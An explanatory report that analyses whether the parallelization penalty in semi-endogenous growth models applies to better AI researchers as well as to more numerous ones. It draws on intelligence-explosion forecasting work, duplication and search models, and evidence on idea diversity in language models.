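# Does the penalty for adding researchers also apply to better researchers?

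## The discount on extra researchers and the question it leaves open

Economists who study long-run growth often treat discovery as a form of production, with an equation that links the number of researchers to the output of new ideas. Many versions include a discount on numbers, in which doubling a field's researchers less than doubles the pace of discovery. This is because people repeat each other's work, wait for each other and need time to coordinate. Forecasters have used the equation to estimate how fast AI would improve if AI systems took over the research that improves them. AI researchers can become more capable as well as more numerous, and it is unclear whether the discount should apply to capability too. This question matters less for human science, where the ability of the average researcher changes slowly.

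Suppose two laboratories each have 100 researchers of the same standard. The first hires 900 more like them. The second replaces its 100 researchers with 100 who would each do ten times as much research in a year, working alone. If the discount applies equally to both, the two laboratories advance at the same pace. If it comes only from having more people, the second advances faster, perhaps much faster. The standard equation gives a figure only for the first laboratory.

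### The idea equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In work on AI it usually stands for software efficiency, or how little computing power a system needs for a given level of performance. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the pace of discovery, measured as how much A rises per unit of time. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

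The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty, which economists also call the stepping-on-toes effect. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, and twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. At λ = 0.6 (an illustrative value), doubling the researchers multiplies the pace by 2^0.6, or 1.52. The first laboratory, with ten times its former staff, would make discoveries 10^0.6 = 3.98 times as fast. To reach a tenfold pace by hiring alone, it would need about 46 times its original staff.

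The penalty has several causes. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, explains it by duplication, since twice as many people looking for ideas at the same time may make less than twice as many distinct discoveries. Some steps also have to follow others, so extra people wait; nobody can analyse an experiment before it has run. And a larger group spends more of its time dividing up tasks and passing on results. λ combines these effects in one number, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The breakdown hardly matters to a manager who only wants to know what extra hiring will achieve, but it matters a great deal when the staff gets better without growing, because a cause that depends on the number of researchers may then disappear while another remains.

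The exponent β measures fishing-out, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares research to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch can make the next one harder. Old discoveries also make today's researchers more productive, and 1−β is the net result of these two opposing effects. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of technology, δ L^λ / A^β. Whenever β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces smaller and smaller percentage gains. With illustrative values of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, a laboratory needs 2.5 times as many researchers to keep up the same growth rate each time technology doubles.

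Historical evidence supports including such a term. Jones notes that US income per head grew by a steady 1.8 percent a year for 125 years. Growth did not speed up even though the share of American workers who were scientists and engineers in research and development tripled between 1950 and 1993. Economists call models of this type semi-endogenous because researchers inside the model produce the ideas, but steady growth lasts only as long as the number of researchers keeps rising.

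### Copies, thinking speed and capability

An AI developer can expand its research workforce by running more copies of a system, making each copy think faster, or building a more capable system.

Copies are AI researchers of equal ability that run at the same time. The research organisation Forethought estimates in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the computing power used to train a frontier system could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. Thinking speed is how much work one researcher of given ability does per unit of calendar time; Forethought considers a system that does a month of thinking each day. Copies and speed draw on the same computing power, so a developer can use a gain in efficiency to increase either. Capability is how good one researcher is when number and speed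 stay fixed. A more capable researcher picks more promising experiments, notices design flaws before a run begins and learns more from the results.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, combine three trends into one total: the best models are getting smarter, models of a given standard are getting cheaper to run, and developers have more computing power to run them on. They conclude that total cognitive labour from AI is growing more than 500 times faster than total human cognitive labour. They track the best models by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Including the improvements that developers make after the main training run, they estimate that effective compute grows more than thirtyfold a year. But a model with thirty times the effective compute is not necessarily a researcher thirty times as good,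 and a single total for cognitive labour needs some way to convert better models into an equivalent number of extra models.

Extra copies fit the idea equation without any trouble, since L is a count of researchers. Faster thinking fits less neatly. If every researcher and every experiment ran at twice the speed, the same discoveries would arrive in half the time and the pace would double, whereas twice as many researchers at λ = 0.6 would raise it by a factor of only 1.52. (In practice, experiments may not speed up along with thought.)

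The simple model in *Growth and Ideas* has no separate term for researchers' ability. It varies only their number, and outstanding talent comes with a larger population, which, as Jones puts it, "means more Mozarts and Newtons". A modeller could represent better researchers by raising δ, the productivity of each one, in which case the penalty would not apply to the improvement. The modeller could instead count one better researcher as several ordinary ones in L, and the penalty would apply in full. Jones does roughly the latter in the richer model of the same work, where human capital (the number of people multiplied by the skill of each) replaces the head count as the quantity raised to the power λ. But he justifies a λ below one by duplication among a larger number of researchers, which does not imply that the same number of more skilled researchers would duplicate each other's work to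 the same degree.

### The feedback loop

This would be a small technical matter for human science, but in AI research, better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software further. The statistician I. J. Good described the extreme case of this feedback loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Fishing-out works against the loop because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

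Forethought illustrates the contest with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of AI software efficiency takes two papers. The same hardware can then run two researchers, and four after the next doubling. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each new doubling takes. The table shows one case in which that number triples with each doubling and another in which it grows by half.

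| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed, if the requirement triples | Months taken | Papers needed, if it grows by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

When the requirement triples, progress fizzles out. When it grows by half, the doublings come faster and faster, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; researchers take the infinity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality at some earlier point. The toy model has no parallelization penalty, since two researchers write exactly twice as many papers as one. Forethought acknowledges that it also leaves out improvements in capability, so the researchers become cheaper to run but never better.

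The balance between the two forces depends on the returns to research effort, r, which Forethought defines as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of software takes less than twice the effort of the one before, so a workforce that has also doubled finishes sooner; if r is below 1, it finishes later. If the first doubling takes a month, then at r = 0.7 each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, while at r = 3 the next four take about 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Forethought's best guess for r with hardware fixed is about 0.5 to 2, a range that includes 1.

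The penalty on numbers affects r, because r equals λ/β when research effort grows steadily. With the illustrative values from before, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, each doubling of software supplies twice as many researchers, but holding the growth rate steady requires 2.5 times as many, so r is 0.75 and progress slows. If each doubling of software instead makes every researcher twice as good, and the discount does not apply to that improvement, the exponent on researchers' contribution is 1 instead of 0.6, r rises to 1.25, and progress accelerates. These calculations are illustrations, not forecasts, and they differ only in how they treat better researchers.

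### An explosion of labour or of intelligence

Much of the recent modelling avoids the choice by leaving rising capability out. Ord sets out the usual step. Total AI labour is the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Substituting this into the idea equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C fixed, growth is faster than exponential when the exponent on A exceeds 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. (Ord calls this exponent r, but it is different from the r above.) Every gain in software efficiency enters the equation as extra labour, and the penalty applies to all of it.

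Ord points out that this model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a "labour explosion", in which AI researchers multiply without getting any smarter, rather than a true intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence and the best path would presumably involve both. He adds that the lack of a model of rising intelligence remains an important gap. This gap is most serious near the threshold, because growth that fizzles out in a model without capability gains might continue in a model that includes them.

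Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) partly fill this gap in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They model AI capability separately, so that more efficient algorithms raise capability and greater capability speeds up further improvements. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a one percent increase in an input. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of these two elasticities exceeds β from the idea equation. The labour-only model has λ in place of that product. Capability could therefore matter more or less than extra copies, and the equation alone does not settle which.

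Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They put the actual figure at around 9 percent since the launch of coding agents, and they see evidence that it has been rising. But the 9 percent estimate is based on reports of how much AI helps human engineers, so it cannot show whether a team of better AI researchers would avoid the penalty for adding researchers.

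Another difficulty is that capability has no natural unit. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which determines the odds of one player beating another, and on that measure the programs have improved exponentially. "Twice as capable" therefore means little until someone chooses a scale, and any exponent on capability changes with the choice. The second laboratory's new staff were ten times as good in the sense that each would do ten times as much research alone. On a scale of examination marks, they might look only slightly better than the people they replaced, though they would make the same discoveries whichever scale was used.

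## Three ways to put researcher quality into the equation

Suppose economists agreed on a scale for capability, and let q be a researcher's score on it, with q = 1 for an ordinary researcher. If everyone in a laboratory has the same q, a modeller can add q to the idea equation in three ways.

One is to put quality inside the penalty:

dA/dt = δ (qL)^λ A^(1−β)

Ability and numbers are then interchangeable, so in the earlier example, the laboratory with ten times the staff advances as fast as the one whose staff are ten times as good.

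The modeller can also put quality outside the penalty:

dA/dt = δ q L^λ A^(1−β)

Here λ applies only to the head count, and researchers who are ten times as good make discoveries ten times as fast.

The most general form gives quality an exponent of its own, the quality exponent θ:

dA/dt = δ q^θ L^λ A^(1−β)

Setting θ = λ gives the form with quality inside the penalty, and setting θ = 1 gives the form with quality outside it. Between these values, part of the penalty applies to better researchers. With θ = 0.8, for example, a tenfold gain in capability makes discovery 6.3 times as fast. The algebra also allows θ to be lower than λ, if greater ability did less for progress than adding researchers, or higher than 1.

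### How many extra researchers a better one is worth

A k-fold gain in capability multiplies the pace of discovery by k^θ, while an m-fold increase in the number of researchers multiplies it by m^λ. The two have the same effect when m^λ = k^θ, which gives

m = k^(θ/λ)

For an AI developer, m is the number of copies of the old system that would have to replace each copy of the new one to keep the same pace. The table gives illustrative values for a tenfold gain in capability.

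| Quality exponent | Ordinary researchers that each better one is worth, at λ = 0.6 | The same, at λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| θ = λ (full penalty) | 10 | 10 |
| θ = 0.8 | 22 | 100 |
| θ = 1 (no penalty) | 46 | 316 |
| θ = 1.2 | 100 | 1,000 |

The copy-equivalent grows as λ falls because a harsher penalty makes extra copies a poorer substitute for better researchers. At λ = 0.2 and θ = 1, each better researcher would be worth 100,000 ordinary ones. The conversion might fail for very large workforces. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) doubts that one value of λ can hold at every scale, since only a finite number of researchers can work productively at once with the tools available at the time. Beyond that number, extra copies would add nothing, so no number of them would match an improvement in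 quality that still helped.

At λ = 1 there is no penalty for adding researchers, so placing q inside or outside the brackets makes no difference. Above 1 the ranking reverses, and an increase in q has a larger effect inside the brackets. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use a λ of 1.40, the average of estimates for three subfields of AI research. If that were right, doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace, and with θ = 1, one researcher with ten times the capability would equal only about five ordinary researchers.

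The conversion also assumes that the whole workforce improves together, as it does when a developer replaces one model with the next. If a team of 100 ordinary researchers hired a single star who was ten times as good, that recruit would be worth about 16 ordinary recruits instead of 46, with λ = 0.6, θ = 1 and q as the team's average capability. The figure is lower because the penalty is greatest for very large expansions, and adding 16 people to a team of 100 is a small one. A laboratory's experience with star hires could therefore understate what it would gain from improving everybody.

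### The problem of units

These figures depend on what "ten times as capable" means. Two natural definitions determine θ, at least in part, before anyone collects data.

The first way is to define a system's q as the number of ordinary researchers who would do as well. A system with q = 10 matches ten ordinary researchers by definition, so θ has to equal λ. The penalty applies in full, but only because of the choice of unit. If a new system turned out to match 46 ordinary researchers, a modeller using this definition would record its capability as 46 rather than conclude that it had escaped the penalty.

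The other definition of q is what one researcher produces working alone. With one researcher, L = 1 and the pace of discovery is proportional to q^θ. Since q also measures that pace, θ must be 1. Putting quality inside the penalty contradicts this definition, because at λ = 0.6 a researcher with ten times the solo output would have only 3.98 times the solo output.

This builds in only part of the exemption, since researchers who do ten times as much alone might not do ten times as much together. Suppose one copy of a new AI system, working alone, makes ten times as much progress as one copy of its predecessor. A developer could then compare a team of 100 copies of the new system with a team of 100 copies of the old one. If the new team also makes ten times as much progress, the penalty does not apply to the improvement. If it makes only 3.98 times as much, the penalty applies in full at λ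 = 0.6. If it makes 6.3 times as much, θ would be 0.8 for teams of that size. The developer would have to measure solo work and teamwork separately, because neither measurement can substitute for the other.

Measuring researcher quality by something outside the research itself, such as effective compute, avoids assuming an answer in advance. Developers can estimate effective compute without knowing how much research a model will do. But the exponent then also reflects how quickly research ability rises with effective compute.

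Comparing θ with λ can mislead unless the unit of researcher quality is stated. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute doubles what a system produces alone, and this advantage carries over fully to a team, so no penalty applies. Then θ is 1 if quality is measured in solo output, but about 0.3 if it is measured in effective compute, because a tenfold rise in compute only doubles the pace. The second value is lower than a λ of 0.6, even though capability suffers no penalty. With that λ, the upgrade is worth 3.2 copies whichever unit is used.

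The forecasting question is also less sensitive to units than θ is. If capability rises faster on one scale than on another, θ is proportionally smaller on that scale, so the product of capability growth and θ stays the same. This is why the condition for self-sustaining progress that Cunningham and colleagues give multiplies two elasticities. It is an error to combine capability growth from one scale with θ from another, such as growth in effective compute with the θ = 1 that belongs to solo output.

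Test scores are even harder to use. A system that goes from 90 to 99 percent on a test has raised its score by 10 percent and cut its mistakes by 90 percent. Either change could be used as the gain in q, and the two imply very different exponents. A score also cannot rise above 100 percent, so a single power of it cannot describe progress for long.

Chan and colleagues face the same problem when they choose a measure of software quality. They want one number to cover both efficiency and capability, but find it unclear how to trade one against the other. For capability gains, they assume that the effective number of researchers rises in direct proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. It sets θ equal to λ on the scale of training efficiency. In the example above, where tenfold effective compute doubles solo output, the correct θ on that scale would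 be half of λ, even though better researchers faced no penalty.

### How growth economists have handled quality

Economists studying human research have mostly placed quality inside the penalty or left it out. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, provide the most widely used measure. They divide spending on research and development by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, and call the result the effective number of researchers. If the average graduate earns $100,000, a laboratory that spends $20 million has 200 effective researchers. It could be employing 200 people at the average wage or 100 people at twice the wage, and the measure treats the two as equal. (Money spent on equipment counts as well, so the figure is not purely about people.)

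The advantage of this method over counting heads is that if firms hire the best researchers first, the less talented ones they hire later should earn less and so add less to the total. By this measure, research effort in semiconductors rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, while the density of transistors on a chip kept growing at about 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues conclude that the growth rate per effective researcher fell by the same factor.

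Their main calculations use λ = 1, so it doesn't matter whether quality belongs inside or outside the penalty. They give several reasons for the choice. Wages already adjust for the depletion of talent, one effect that a λ below 1 might otherwise have to capture. A lower λ would change the size of the decline in research productivity but not its direction. A sudden doubling of research may also cause more duplication than a gradual one. Finally, economists have not agreed on a value for λ.

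Bloom and colleagues also check their results with λ = 3/4, where the placement does matter. The exponent then applies to the effective number of researchers, which includes any extra weight given to better-paid ones. The 18-fold rise in semiconductor research becomes an 8.7-fold rise, whether it came from more people or from better-paid people. In explaining their treatment of λ, they give no evidence that 100 better researchers duplicate each other's work as much as 200 ordinary ones. They did not need any to find out whether research productivity had fallen, because it had fallen under either assumption.

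Wages also capture only part of what q is supposed to measure. If every graduate in the country became twice as good and earned twice as much, research spending would double, but so would the wage it is divided by, so the effective number of researchers wouldn't change. Any faster progress would be counted as higher research productivity instead. Under this measure, the penalty therefore applies to differences in quality between researchers but not to a general rise in quality. Replacing every copy of an AI model with a new one is more like a general rise than like hiring a better-paid researcher.

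In the 2002 paper that explains λ by duplication, Jones weights each researcher by human capital per person raised to a power, which I call η (Jones calls it θ). Jones adds these weights up across countries and applies λ to the total. The exponents multiply, so θ as defined in this report is ηλ. With η = 1, a researcher with twice the human capital counts as two researchers, and the penalty applies in full. To exempt quality from the penalty, η would have to be 1/λ, or 1.67 at λ = 0.6. Jones requires only that η not be negative, so the model allows the full penalty, a complete exemption or anything in between.

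When Jones turns to the data, however, he sets η to zero, which removes quality from the calculation. He argues that employers probably require a certain level of education from researchers, so a rise in the whole population's schooling would do little to change researcher quality. This is a reason to think q has stayed roughly constant, but it doesn't show how a change in q would affect the pace of discovery.

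The omission made little difference in the period Jones studied. The average schooling of American adults rose by about four years between 1950 and 1993, and Jones assumes each extra year raises a worker's productivity by 7 percent. Even if researchers had improved as much as other workers, their quality would have risen only about 30 percent. Over the same years, the number of researchers in the five leading economies grew about eightfold. At λ = 0.6, eight times as many researchers raise the pace of discovery by a factor of 3.5. The 30 percent improvement in quality would add another 17 percent with the full penalty or 30 percent with none, a difference too small to show up in growth statistics. If quality had also risen eightfold, it would have multiplied the pace by 3.5 with the full penalty or by 8 with none.

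The average quality of researchers may have fallen. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use a semi-endogenous growth model in which workers of differing ability decide whether to go into research. They combine the model with earnings data and estimate that researchers' average ability fell substantially as the research sector expanded. They argue that this accounts for a substantial part of the long decline in research productivity, and that the effect is temporary. If they are right, anyone who fitted the idea equation to head counts alone would mistake falling q for a harsher parallelization penalty or for ideas becoming harder to find.

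Forecasters of AI progress face the same choice. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, list uniform labour quality as a simplifying assumption, while *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) tracks research taste separately from coding.

### Why the exponent could be greater than one

Both the full penalty and the complete exemption assume that enough ordinary researchers can always match a better one, but Chan and colleagues suggest that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. In that case, they note, capability gains would expand the effective workforce by more than their proportional assumption implies.

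Their point establishes that θ can be greater than λ, but the effect must be larger for θ to exceed 1. At λ = 0.6, a researcher who is twice as good would have to be worth more than 3.2 ordinary ones, or one who is ten times as good would have to be worth more than 46. This could happen if better researchers completed more projects and those projects were also more valuable. Suppose that doubling capability lets a team finish twice as many projects in a year, and that each is worth 50% more because the team can attempt harder problems. Progress then triples, so θ is 1.58 and each better researcher is worth about six ordinary ones.

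This is compatible with defining q as solo output, which requires θ to be 1 for a lone researcher, if q is measured on ordinary tasks. An evaluator can say that one researcher is ten times as productive as another only by comparing them on tasks that both can complete. If the next advance depends on a problem that only the better researcher can solve, the ratio on ordinary tasks understates the advantage. The weaker researcher's output on that problem is zero, so the ratio there has no finite value.

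With an ability threshold of this kind, the exponent θ changes with capability. Below the threshold, neither more capability nor more copies help solve the problem. At the threshold, a small improvement makes progress possible, so θ is enormous there. Above it, further improvement may only bring the solution sooner. A field with many open problems of varying difficulty would smooth out these jumps, and a constant θ might then be a fair approximation over a limited range. Its value would depend on how many valuable problems are just beyond researchers' current ability, and the idea equation doesn't determine that number.

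Language models provide an extreme case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that effective compute grew by a factor of close to ten million between GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), counting improvements made after the main training run. If θ equalled λ on that scale, ten million copies of GPT-2 could do the research of one copy of GPT-4. But the best language models of 2019 could barely write coherent text, and it is hard to see how any number of them could together have designed and interpreted an experiment. The copy-equivalent is therefore probably infinite for most research tasks in this case.

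The next upgrade need not have an infinite copy-equivalent, or even a large one. GPT-2 fell below the threshold for almost every research task, whereas two recent systems may both be able to do most of the work, with the newer one doing it better. If most of the remaining work is routine, such as running the same test with many different settings, the old system may already do it well enough. Greater capability would then add little, and θ could be lower than λ. A developer can find out how much an upgrade adds only by comparing specific systems on specific research problems, and a value of θ from one generation of models may not hold for the next.

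## Duplicated work: when better researchers repeat each other and when they do not

Jones attributes the parallelization penalty to duplicated work. Whether better researchers escape it depends on how they are better. Researchers who work through the same ideas faster will repeat their colleagues' discoveries more often, while those who can find ideas that were previously out of reach may not repeat them any more often than before.

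### A small model of overlapping searches

This subsection uses the report's own model, which is far simpler than real research. A field contains M findable ideas, all equally valuable and equally easy to find. Each of N researchers finds q different ideas a year, at random, and does not learn what the others have found until the year ends. A researcher's solo output is q ideas a year.

Take any one idea. A single researcher misses it with probability 1 − q/M, and all N researchers miss it with probability (1 − q/M)^N. The number of distinct ideas that the team can expect to find is therefore

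M(1 − (1 − q/M)^N)

With M = 100 and q = 10, one researcher finds 10 ideas. Ten researchers make 100 finds, but only about 65 of these are distinct ideas, and the rest are repeats. The table shows what happens when this team grows or improves.

| Change to the team of ten | Researchers (N) | Finds per researcher (q) | Findable ideas (M) | Distinct ideas found | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 100 | 65 | – |
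| Twice as many researchers | 20 | 10 | 100 | 88 | 35 percent |
| Twice the pace | 10 | 20 | 100 | 89 | 37 percent |
| Twice the pace, half as much reach again | 10 | 20 | 150 | 114 | 75 percent |
| Twice the pace, twice the reach | 10 | 20 | 200 | 130 | 100 percent |
| Twice the reach only | 10 | 10 | 200 | 80 | 23 percent |

Doubling everyone's pace does little more than doubling the staff. Over this range λ is 0.43 and θ is 0.45, so a team whose members only get faster faces nearly the full penalty. A lone researcher who doubles in pace faces no penalty and finds 20 ideas instead of 10, because one researcher doesn't find the same idea twice. This also explains why pace has a small advantage over numbers. One researcher with q = 20 finds 20 different ideas, while two with q = 10 find 19 on average, since they overlap by one. Each researcher of double pace is worth about 2.1 ordinary ones,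 whatever the size of the team.

The result changes when better researchers can also find ideas that nobody could find before. If M and q both double, each researcher still covers a tenth of the field, so the share of finds that are repeats stays the same and the team finds exactly twice as much. There is then no penalty on quality, and θ is 1. The copy-equivalent is infinite because ordinary researchers can find only 100 ideas, however many researchers there are. If M grows by half while q doubles, θ is about 0.81.

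Duplication matters more in a crowded field. With 1,000 findable ideas, the original ten researchers would find 96, and doubling either their number or their pace would raise the total to about 182, so neither change would incur much of a penalty. In a field of 100 ideas, some of the discount comes from using up the supply. Even with perfect coordination, ten researchers of double pace could not find more than 100 ideas, so most of the gap between their 89 and the 130 found with double reach is fishing-out, which β captures in the idea equation. M is perhaps best read as the number of ideas that look worth pursuing at a given time, which can be small even in a large field.

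The researchers in this model also work for a year without sharing results. If they compared lists halfway through and skipped what others had found, ten researchers working at double speed would find about 99 ideas and twenty ordinary ones about 98. About half of the 200 finds would still be repeats, since there are only 100 ideas, but they would miss only 1 or 2 ideas instead of 11 or 12. Faster researchers therefore gain more if they exchange results more often.

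An AI developer with a fixed amount of computing power can also choose to run fewer, faster copies. Ten researchers with q = 10 find 65 different ideas, two with q = 50 find 75, and one with q = 100 finds all 100. The total is 100 finds each time, counting repeats, but fewer searchers repeat each other less. Faster thinking can therefore beat extra copies, even though a large team that speeds up still faces a penalty.

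### Apple-picking: pace and height

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026), by two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, separates how fast a researcher finds improvements to an algorithm from which improvements the researcher can find. In the model, possible improvements are apples on a tree. Humans can pick anywhere on the tree. An AI agent is a robot that may pick faster or more cheaply but cannot reach above a certain height.

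Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach (Cunningham and Shetty write it as λ, which has another meaning here). Let x_H and x_A be the amounts spent on human and agent effort, and s_H and s_A the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. Then

apples remaining = h e^(−s_H x_H − s_A x_A) + (1 − h) e^(−s_H x_H)

The first term counts the low apples, which both humans and agents can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only humans can pick. The agents' pace appears only multiplied by the amount spent on them. Doubling their pace therefore has the same effect as doubling their number, so the full penalty applies to a faster pace too. How high the agents can reach enters the formula separately.

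Suppose agents can reach 60 percent of the apples on a tree, and a given budget lets them pick 80 percent of those, or 48 percent of all the apples. Doubling either the number of agents or their pace raises the harvest to 58 percent, and a tenfold increase raises it only to 60 percent. If the original number of agents, working at the original pace, could reach 90 percent of the apples, they would harvest 72 percent.

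Cunningham and Shetty conclude that one agent can be as good as one human while "two agents are not as good as two humans". The second agent looks for improvements that the first has already found, whereas a second human can still find harder ones. On what they describe as a very loose reading of the evidence in March 2026, agents could advance a well-studied algorithm by as much as a professional would in a week to a month, but needed a better model or better supporting software to go further.

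One of their examples is a public contest to train a small language model to the standard of GPT-2 as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new training method from original human research, saved 21 percent in a single step. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent by replacing slow code with faster library calls and merging two operations on the chip. These examples show that improvements differ in depth, but none is more recent than early 2026, so they are a poor guide to how high later agents can reach. In the model, each taller generation brings a burst of new discoveries.

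In a second version of the model, the apples that agents pick make the next generation taller. Cunningham and Shetty assume that each generation clears everything within its reach before the next one appears, so the number and pace of agents drop out and only height matters. Progress without human help then sustains itself if there are enough apples just above the agents' current height. If one more point of height brings 0.6 percent of the tree within reach, and each extra 1 percent harvested adds two points of height to the next generation, one point leads to 1.2 and the process builds. If a point of height brings in only 0.4 percent, it leads to 0.8 and the process fades. (The figures are illustrative.)

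Cunningham and Shetty also connect the model to the idea equation. They choose a relation between apples picked and the level of technology that makes human effort behave as it does in that equation, with the same percentage return at every scale. The return to agent effort then shrinks towards zero as agents pick the apples they can reach. Agent effort alone cannot take technology past a ceiling of (ln(1/(1 − h)))^(1/β), where h is the share of the tree that agents can reach. With β = 1, raising that share from 90 to 99 percent doubles the ceiling, so a seemingly small extension of reach can raise technology more than adding any number of copies.

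In the model, however, two agents working at the same time leave the same apples on the tree as one agent working for twice as long. Some of the apparent penalty on extra copies therefore comes from using up the apples within the agents' reach (fishing-out), which better coordination would not prevent. The model also assumes that pickers search without regard to what others have found. Cunningham and Shetty note that people can direct their attention, and they are unsure how much this would change the results.

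### Prioritised search: better aim

A better researcher may also be better at choosing among ideas that everyone can reach. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a scientist looking for a design that works, such as a molecule that binds to a particular protein. Theory, intuition or AI gives each candidate a predicted probability of success. The scientist tests the most likely candidates first and stops at the first success, or when the next candidate is too unlikely to justify the cost of a test.

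Better prediction moves likely candidates up the list. Suppose a scientist working alone is willing to run up to ten tests, stopping at the first success. If each of the top ten candidates has a 5 percent chance of working, the search succeeds 40 percent of the time and takes eight tests on average. If a better list raises each chance to 10 percent, the search succeeds 65 percent of the time and takes 6.5 tests on average.

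Agrawal and colleagues also compare testing candidates one at a time with testing them all at once. With the better list, ten simultaneous tests have the same 65 percent chance of success, but the scientist has to run all ten because she can't stop after an early success. Simultaneous testing can still be better when tests are slow, since the whole set finishes in the time of one. When tests are faster, working down the list in order becomes more attractive. A single fast tester may therefore waste less effort than many slow ones, much as fewer, faster searchers repeat each other less.

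The value of a better list to a team depends on whether everyone has the same one. Agrawal and colleagues sketch an extension in which several competitors each have a different list, and assume that the search space is so large that the top parts of the lists do not overlap. This assumption, which rules out duplication, might be reasonable for rival laboratories with different methods, but copies of one AI system would tend to produce the same list.

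In *AI in Science*, the same three economists (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) later put better search directly into an idea equation. They multiply the number of scientists by a productivity term, which is the product of productivity in forming questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. Doubling any one of these doubles the pace of discovery. But doubling the number of scientists does too, because its exponent is also 1, so the model has no penalty for adding researchers and can't be used to test whether better search avoids one.

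*The Shared Discovery Paradox* (Nakajima, 2026) models what can happen when the lists do overlap. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize. Eight searchers each receive an independent clue that names the right box 20 percent of the time, and each may open one box. If they all follow their own clues, someone finds the prize 83 percent of the time. If they pool their clues and all open the box named by the most clues, each searcher's chance of finding the prize rises from 20 to 38 percent, but the group's chance falls from 83 to 38 percent. The group would have a better chance, 50 percent, if the searchers ignored the clues and opened eight different boxes.

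In this case, the improvement nearly doubles each searcher's chance of success alone but more than halves the group's, which makes θ negative. The group does worse because everyone acts on the same recommendation. When a coordinator uses the pooled clues to send the searchers to the eight most likely boxes, they succeed 86 percent of the time. Improving each searcher also doesn't cause the problem if their clues stay independent. With eight separate clues that are each right 40 percent of the time, the group would succeed 98 percent of the time.

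Nakajima attributes the paradox to sparse evidence. When clues are very reliable, the favourite box is almost always the right one, and it hardly matters that everyone opens it. The model also gives each searcher only one attempt. In practice, researchers who saw that the favourite box was empty would try another, so a shared ranking may only delay the discovery. Still, evidence at the frontier of a field is often weak, and researchers with excellent but identical judgement could put much of their effort into the same few projects.

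### Copies with the same blind spots

Copies of an AI system have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the system responds, so they may overlook the same ideas even when given different instructions. In the search model, this makes M smaller than it would be for a varied team.

Suppose a field has 100 findable ideas, but every copy of a particular system can think of only the same 40. If each copy finds ten ideas, ten copies will find about 38 between them, compared with 65 for ten researchers without shared blind spots. Doubling the number of copies raises the total to just under 40, a gain of about 6 percent, and so does doubling the number of ideas each copy finds without removing its blind spots. If the developer instead replaces five of the ten original copies with five copies of a different system that can think of 40 other ideas, the team finds 61.

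An upgrade can also keep its full value when copies overlap completely. If ten copies always make the same ten finds, the team finds no more than one copy would alone. Extra copies then add nothing (λ = 0), while doubling each copy's output doubles the team's from 10 finds to 20 (θ = 1). Strong similarity always makes extra copies less useful, but it reduces the value of an upgrade only if the copies have nearly run out of ideas or if the upgrade makes them more alike.

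Trammell's main argument concerns limits on how much research can proceed in parallel, but he also considers this similarity a severe limitation of current systems. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, because the hundred would have shared the same biases. But he adds that developers can alter neural networks much more easily than anyone can alter a human brain, so further training, including learning on the job, should eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams of the same size.

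Experiments on product ideas support the first half of this argument. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, for ten fitness product ideas each. They sorted every idea by the area of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of these categories, and the model's covered 89. Within a single session, the model moved on to new categories about as quickly as a person did. Its ideas were less varied overall because separate sessions started in similar places, which is the kind of overlap that matters for copies working in parallel.

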